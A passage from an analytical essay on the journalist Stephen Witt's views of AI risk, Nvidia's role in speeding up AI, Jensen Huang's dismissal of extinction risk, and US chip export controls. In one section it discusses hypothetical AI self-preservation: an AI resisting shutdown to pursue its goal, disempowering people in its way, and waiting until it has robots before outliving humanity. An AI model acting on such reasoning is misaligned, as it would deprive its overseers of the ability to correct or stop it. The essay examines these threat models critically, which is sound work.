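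The larger problem is that both men argued from unrepresentative examples. New species appear all the time and nearly all of them leave the world much as it was, but Witt picked the few that didn't. Roberts relied on technologies that people had survived. People have survived every technology so far, but if one had killed everyone, nobody would be left to count it. Earlier in the conversation, Roberts had noticed this flaw, survivor bias, in Huang's stories about trusting one's intuition. We can't tell from either set of examples how likely AI is to end badly. For that, we would need to know which features of algae or early humans made them so destructive, and whether AI has them.

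### Must an AI want to survive to be dangerous?

Witt proposes a will to live as the feature that matters, but his first example, algae, counts against it. The algae had no will or desires. They did perpetuate themselves, which is the other half of Witt's condition, and that was enough for them to produce so much waste oxygen that it killed other microbes.

An AI might also protect itself as a means to some other goal, without valuing its own life. Connor Leahy, who then ran the AI safety company Conjecture, made the usual argument for this on Clearer Thinking in 2023. He said that whatever goal a system has, it will find energy, intelligence and knowledge of its surroundings useful, so a very intelligent one will by default disempower anyone in its way, without hating them. Survival is useful too. An AI told to run a factory can't do so once it has been switched off, so it has a reason to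 prevent that.

Leahy's argument assumes an AI that pursues its goal without limit and can overcome the people who object. Many AI systems do a limited job and then stop, and developers can try to train models to accept being shut down. Much of the disagreement among researchers is about whether that training will hold in far more capable systems. Still, the argument shows that a desire to survive could follow from almost any ambitious goal, including one that a person chose for good reasons.

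The fact that biology inspired neural networks is a weak reason for concern, though Witt offered it as one. Living things mostly try to stay alive because those that didn't left fewer descendants. Neural networks borrow the idea of the neuron from biology and very little else. Their developers adjust them to produce answers that score well, then keep the models that customers like. This is a kind of selection, but it favours models that please people, and such models may or may not come to resist people.

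An AI also couldn't easily keep itself running without people at present. Witt told Roberts that factories in Taiwan make all the world's most advanced chips, and compared losing them to losing the Saudi oil fields. To outlast humanity, an AI would have to run such factories and the power stations without people, so it would need many of the robots that Witt expects. This is a reason to think that a careful AI would wait until it had them. But it doesn't protect people from an AI that is indifferent to its own future or makes a mistake, because a pathogen it released could keep spreading without chip factories.

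In March, Witt wondered whether AI systems could evolve a desire to survive. His October essay had already imagined a much quicker route, in which a reckless person types an order telling an AI to avoid being turned off and do nothing else. If that would work, the desire wouldn't need to evolve, so his March answer makes the danger sound more remote than the essay did.

Witt's scheme also has no obvious place for people who use an obedient AI to do harm. In its notes to a podcast, Lawfare distinguishes the risk of bad actors who use AI from the risk of AI that goes rogue. The biological story is about rogue AI. If a terrorist had an AI design Bengio's super-coronavirus, the AI would be a tool with no will of its own, so under Witt's scheme the catastrophe would belong to the flourishing world of economics.

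Roberts had asked mostly about jobs and whether machines would make people redundant, and Witt was giving the last answer of a long interview about Nvidia. It would be unfair to conclude that he had stopped worrying about misuse. But he wrongly summarized economics as if economists had found only benefits in new tools. They have long studied the harm that a product does to people who never bought it. Pollution is the standard example, and a weapon that anyone could make with a chatbot would be an extreme one.

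## Does Witt hold Nvidia and Jensen Huang responsible?

Witt says that Nvidia brought modern AI forward by about ten years and that Huang won't think seriously about its dangers. Witt has never publicly blamed Nvidia or Huang for those dangers. A reader who accepts that Huang sped up something dangerous and ignored the warnings will probably blame him, but that takes a further argument that Witt doesn't make.

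### Ten years ahead

In an April 2025 WNYC Studios interview, Witt told David Remnick that without Nvidia "we would be about 10 years behind on AI". He gave the same figure on Modern CTO, and in March 2026 he said on EconTalk that Nvidia had built the modern world.

His case rests on CUDA, software that Nvidia released in 2007 to let scientists use its gaming cards for their own calculations. By Witt's account, Nvidia spent about a billion dollars a year on it while the company's share price stagnated for more than a decade. One early machine for medical imaging cost a couple of million dollars and had two customers, both doctors. Well-funded scientists could already get time on a supercomputer, so CUDA mostly suited people with little money and unpopular ideas, such as the few researchers who still believed in neural networks around 2010. Witt compares Nvidia to a man who makes ever bigger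 propellers for boats that don't need them, and the researchers to a man who keeps pushing a glider off a cliff.

This is a good explanation of what happened, but Witt doesn't explain how he gets from it to ten years. Taken literally, the figure means AI in April 2025 would have been at its 2015 level, before the transformer. He told Roberts that Nvidia's competitors are five to ten years behind, which may be where the number comes from. But they are behind in a market that Nvidia dominates, and without Nvidia, other companies would have had its customers and some of its engineers. Witt himself says that 30 or 40 firms were trying to make 3D graphics chips in the mid-1990s, and that Intel had its own project like Nvidia's in the 2000s. A delay of a few years would be easier to defend.

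Witt credits more people and institutions in the book than in his interviews. In a review for The Atlantic, summarised by The Week, James Surowiecki takes Witt's account to show that Nvidia benefited from immigrants, engineers who moved freely between firms, research funded by universities and the federal government, and a patient board. Nvidia would presumably share any blame with them too.

Witt mostly rejects the idea that Nvidia was lucky. He told Roberts that the company was deliberately trying to start a scientific revolution, even if it couldn't predict which one. Luskin (2026), in *TrendMacro conversation with Stephen Witt on Jensen Huang*, also concluded that Huang and Nvidia made their own luck. But Witt also told Modern CTO "I think he got lucky", then partly retracted it.

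It is hard to hold someone responsible for a danger he couldn't have foreseen, and Huang was hardly thinking about AI before 2013. Computer vision, the field in which neural networks broke through, was near the bottom of Nvidia's list of possible uses for its chips. According to *Book review*, Geoffrey Hinton sometimes couldn't get Nvidia to answer his emails in about 2009. In 2013 Bryan Catanzaro, who wanted Nvidia to write software for neural networks, had to appeal directly to Huang because the software team was reluctant. Since then Huang has built AI on purpose, and since 2023 he has known that Hinton and Bengio think it might kill everyone.

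### Huang on the danger

Witt's reports of Huang's views hardly vary. In 2023, Huang made the microwave comparison and also told Witt that AI was only "processing data". In 2025, Witt told Remnick that Huang dismissed Hinton's warnings and thought arguing against AI was as pointless as arguing against electricity or agriculture.

The most extreme version is that Huang sees "zero risk" in developing superintelligence. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy lists this as one of Witt's findings in its notes to the podcast Machines Like Us. Witt didn't use the phrase with Remnick, Roberts or Joel Beasley of Modern CTO, and it may well be a producer's shorthand.

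Huang's own recent statements suggest that he sees at least some risk in AI. In May 2026, in the Milken Institute's *Leading in the Age of AI*, he told the CNBC presenter Becky Quick that the industry has a responsibility to make AI safe and that much of the technology for doing so has yet to be invented. He wanted countries to agree not to use AI against each other, as they have with chemical and nuclear weapons. He also said that self-driving cars should have to pass a test and get a licence.

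But Huang is as dismissive of extinction risk as Witt reports. In July, in Axios' *Jensen Huang is AI's anti-doom evangelist*, he called the idea that AI will end humanity "complete nonsense" and said that scaring workers and companies away from AI was the greater danger. His reason, which he had already given Quick, was that the United States gained so much from the last industrial revolution because it applied the technology, and it could lose its lead if frightened Americans refuse to use AI.

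Quick asked Huang about Hinton, who by her account puts the chance that AI ends human existence at 20 to 30 percent. Huang replied that Hinton was forgetting all the people working to prevent it, and said that for everyone trying to make AI smarter, ten times as many are trying to keep it safe. Hinton had complained that the ratio was ninety-nine to one the other way, counting only work on preventing a takeover. The two ratios differ by a factor of about a thousand, partly because Huang counted people who stop AI from making things up and help it produce useful work, which covers a large part of the industry. Hinton's ratio is surely much closer to the truth if only work on preventing a takeover counts.

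Huang also told Quick that engineers can't foresee every fault, so they have to put a product on the market, see what goes wrong and fix it. Cars and aircraft did become safer this way. But people can only fix a failure they survive, so this doesn't answer someone worried about extinction. His argument that engineers must understand AI because they keep improving it doesn't answer that worry either. People can improve things they don't understand, as farmers did when they bred better wheat for thousands of years before anyone knew what a gene was.

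So the charge of neglect is fair when it concerns the catastrophe Witt fears, but not safety in general. Even people who don't share Witt's fear can make the charge. The academic whose review of the book appeared on Stuff was inclined to agree with Huang that AI is unlikely to wipe out humanity, but thought the possibility deserved more consideration than Huang gives it.

Roberts suggested to Witt that Huang, who is worth over a hundred billion dollars, would find it hard to believe that AI was dangerous. Witt didn't take this up. He does think Huang puts business first, and told Beasley that if AI had made no business sense, Huang would have left it to the academics. He described Huang's true motivation as fear that competitors would copy Nvidia's products and drive its profits to zero. Huang's business interests make bias likely, but they don't show that he is insincere. Huang makes a similar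 accusation himself, and told Axios that some AI companies hope for regulations that would favour them. Both suspicions may be right, but they aren't evidence of how dangerous AI is.

### Trump and the Chinese market

Witt told Remnick in April 2025 that Huang had no politics. As far as Witt could tell, Huang had never made a political donation, and he was the most powerful person in Silicon Valley to miss Donald Trump's inauguration. The LessWrong reviewer objected that Huang had given opinions on immigration and export restrictions.

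This portrait was soon out of date. Witt told Roberts that Huang had "proved me wrong by befriending Donald Trump" as soon as the book was out. Huang and Trump had appeared in public together seven times in a year, and Huang had obtained three things that Trump might have been expected to refuse: permission to sell chips to China, a tariff exemption for Taiwanese products, and visas for Nvidia's engineers. Witt thinks he did it by treating Trump as an engineering problem and adjusting the inputs until he got the output he wanted. In December Witt had told Lichtenberg that Huang was "forced to become a political creature", and compared him to Thomas Cromwell, the adviser to Henry VIII. With Beasley he went further and said that Huang tells Trump what to do, but the Cromwell comparison is better because Henry eventually had Cromwell beheaded.

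Huang had more setbacks than Witt suggested. In April 2025 he attended a dinner at Mar-a-Lago that cost a million dollars a head, after which the White House supposedly paused a plan to restrict the H20, a chip Nvidia was selling in China, Fortune (2025) reported. That same month the government stopped Nvidia from selling some of its chips there without a licence. In August Nvidia and its competitor AMD agreed to hand over 15 percent of their China sales in return for licences. Jennifer Lind, a Dartmouth political scientist, told Fortune (2025) that the deal was ruinous for export controls because it suggested that political whim was deciding what companies could sell. Yet in October Huang was still complaining that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had gone from 95 percent to zero, Fortune (2025) reported. The Wire China (2025) does support Witt's account of Huang's method, describing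 how he got past the bureaucracy and struck deals directly with the president.

Export controls are the American limits on selling advanced chips abroad, above all to China. Witt told The Motley Fool in April 2025 that the ban on such sales was pointless and counterproductive. His remarks to Remnick suggest he thought it pointless because DeepSeek, a Chinese company, had built an excellent model with older Nvidia chips, and counterproductive because it left room in the market for Huawei. People he met in China kept asking him how to build a Chinese Nvidia.

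The main argument for export controls is that China's army and AI companies need advanced chips, so withholding them slows both. An opinion piece in the Taipei Times (2025) said that Washington's greatest fear about Nvidia's sales to China was military use, and that Huang was too optimistic in saying there was no need to worry about it. The main argument against controls is that American values are more likely to shape the world's AI if the world builds it on American technology. According to the newsletter Big Technology, Huang could only hint at this argument.

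Witt's opposition to the ban seems to conflict with his October essay, where he counts rivalry with China among the pressures that push AI forward. If more computing power makes AI smarter, as he told Roberts, then selling more chips to China should make the race closer and faster. His two views are consistent only if the ban doesn't work. A ban that failed to slow China, but convinced its government that it needed its own chip industry, would make the race worse. He may also doubt that the race is as close as politicians think. He told Lichtenberg that Americans now fear an "AI gap" with China as they once feared a missile gap with the Soviet Union. In fact, the United States was well ahead in missiles. But Witt didn't say the AI gap was imaginary too, and may only have meant that fear is a good way to raise money.

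The evidence since then is mixed. In Fox Business' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang warns China has ‘all the chips they need’*, Huang says that Huawei has had a record year and is flourishing in Nvidia's absence. Witt predicted this, but Huang has a motive to say it because he wants to sell chips to China. Axios reported in July that the White House's top science official had accused the Chinese startup Moonshot AI of copying Anthropic's technology, and said it had probably used Nvidia chips to do so. If that is right, Nvidia's chips are still useful to Chinese companies, and a ban they couldn't evade would set China back. Even Huang told Quick that China should not get the latest chips, so Witt's comment to The Motley Fool goes further than Huang's public position a year later.

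### The question of blame

In the October essay Witt mentions Nvidia only as an example of a monopoly. He attributes the pressure to build stronger AI to competition between laboratories, investors' hopes and the rivalry with China. In his account everyone is pushing everyone else, which makes it hard to single out a culprit. When Roberts asked him about the risks in March, he presented Huang's view that AI is a tool as one of two ways to see it, and criticised nobody. Remnick, Roberts and Beasley never asked him whether Huang should behave differently.

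Witt came closest to a verdict in his interview with Beasley. He said he wouldn't call the book a cautionary tale about Huang, but that he had meant to show Huang's negative sides too, and was shocked when teenagers in Asia asked him how they could be more like Huang. The faults he described in these interviews were mostly those of a hard boss and a merciless competitor. In the Beasley interview, he did call Marvin Minsky, an opponent of neural networks, a "cautionary tale". That is an odd choice for someone who fears what neural networks may do, because if they are that dangerous, Minsky's opposition helped delay the danger.

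Witt's reporting would support a stronger charge than he makes. The usual excuse for selling something dangerous, that someone else would sell it otherwise, is weak if Nvidia's competitors are five to ten years behind. The chief executive's excuse that shareholders wouldn't tolerate restraint is also weak, because by Witt's account Huang ignored his for ten years, which is what Witt most admires in him. If Witt is right about Nvidia's lead and Huang's independence, Huang could do more than almost anyone to slow AI down. He has instead used his influence to urge Washington not to restrict AI over scenarios that haven't happened. A critic could blame him for that without believing that Nvidia sped AI up by ten years.

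Huang would have some good replies. Google makes its own AI chips, and many developers now use them, so Nvidia's restraint would slow AI less than it once might have. The companies that train the most powerful models also have more control than Nvidia over how carefully they test and release them. And if Huang is right that fears of extinction are nonsense, slowing AI would delay its benefits for nothing.
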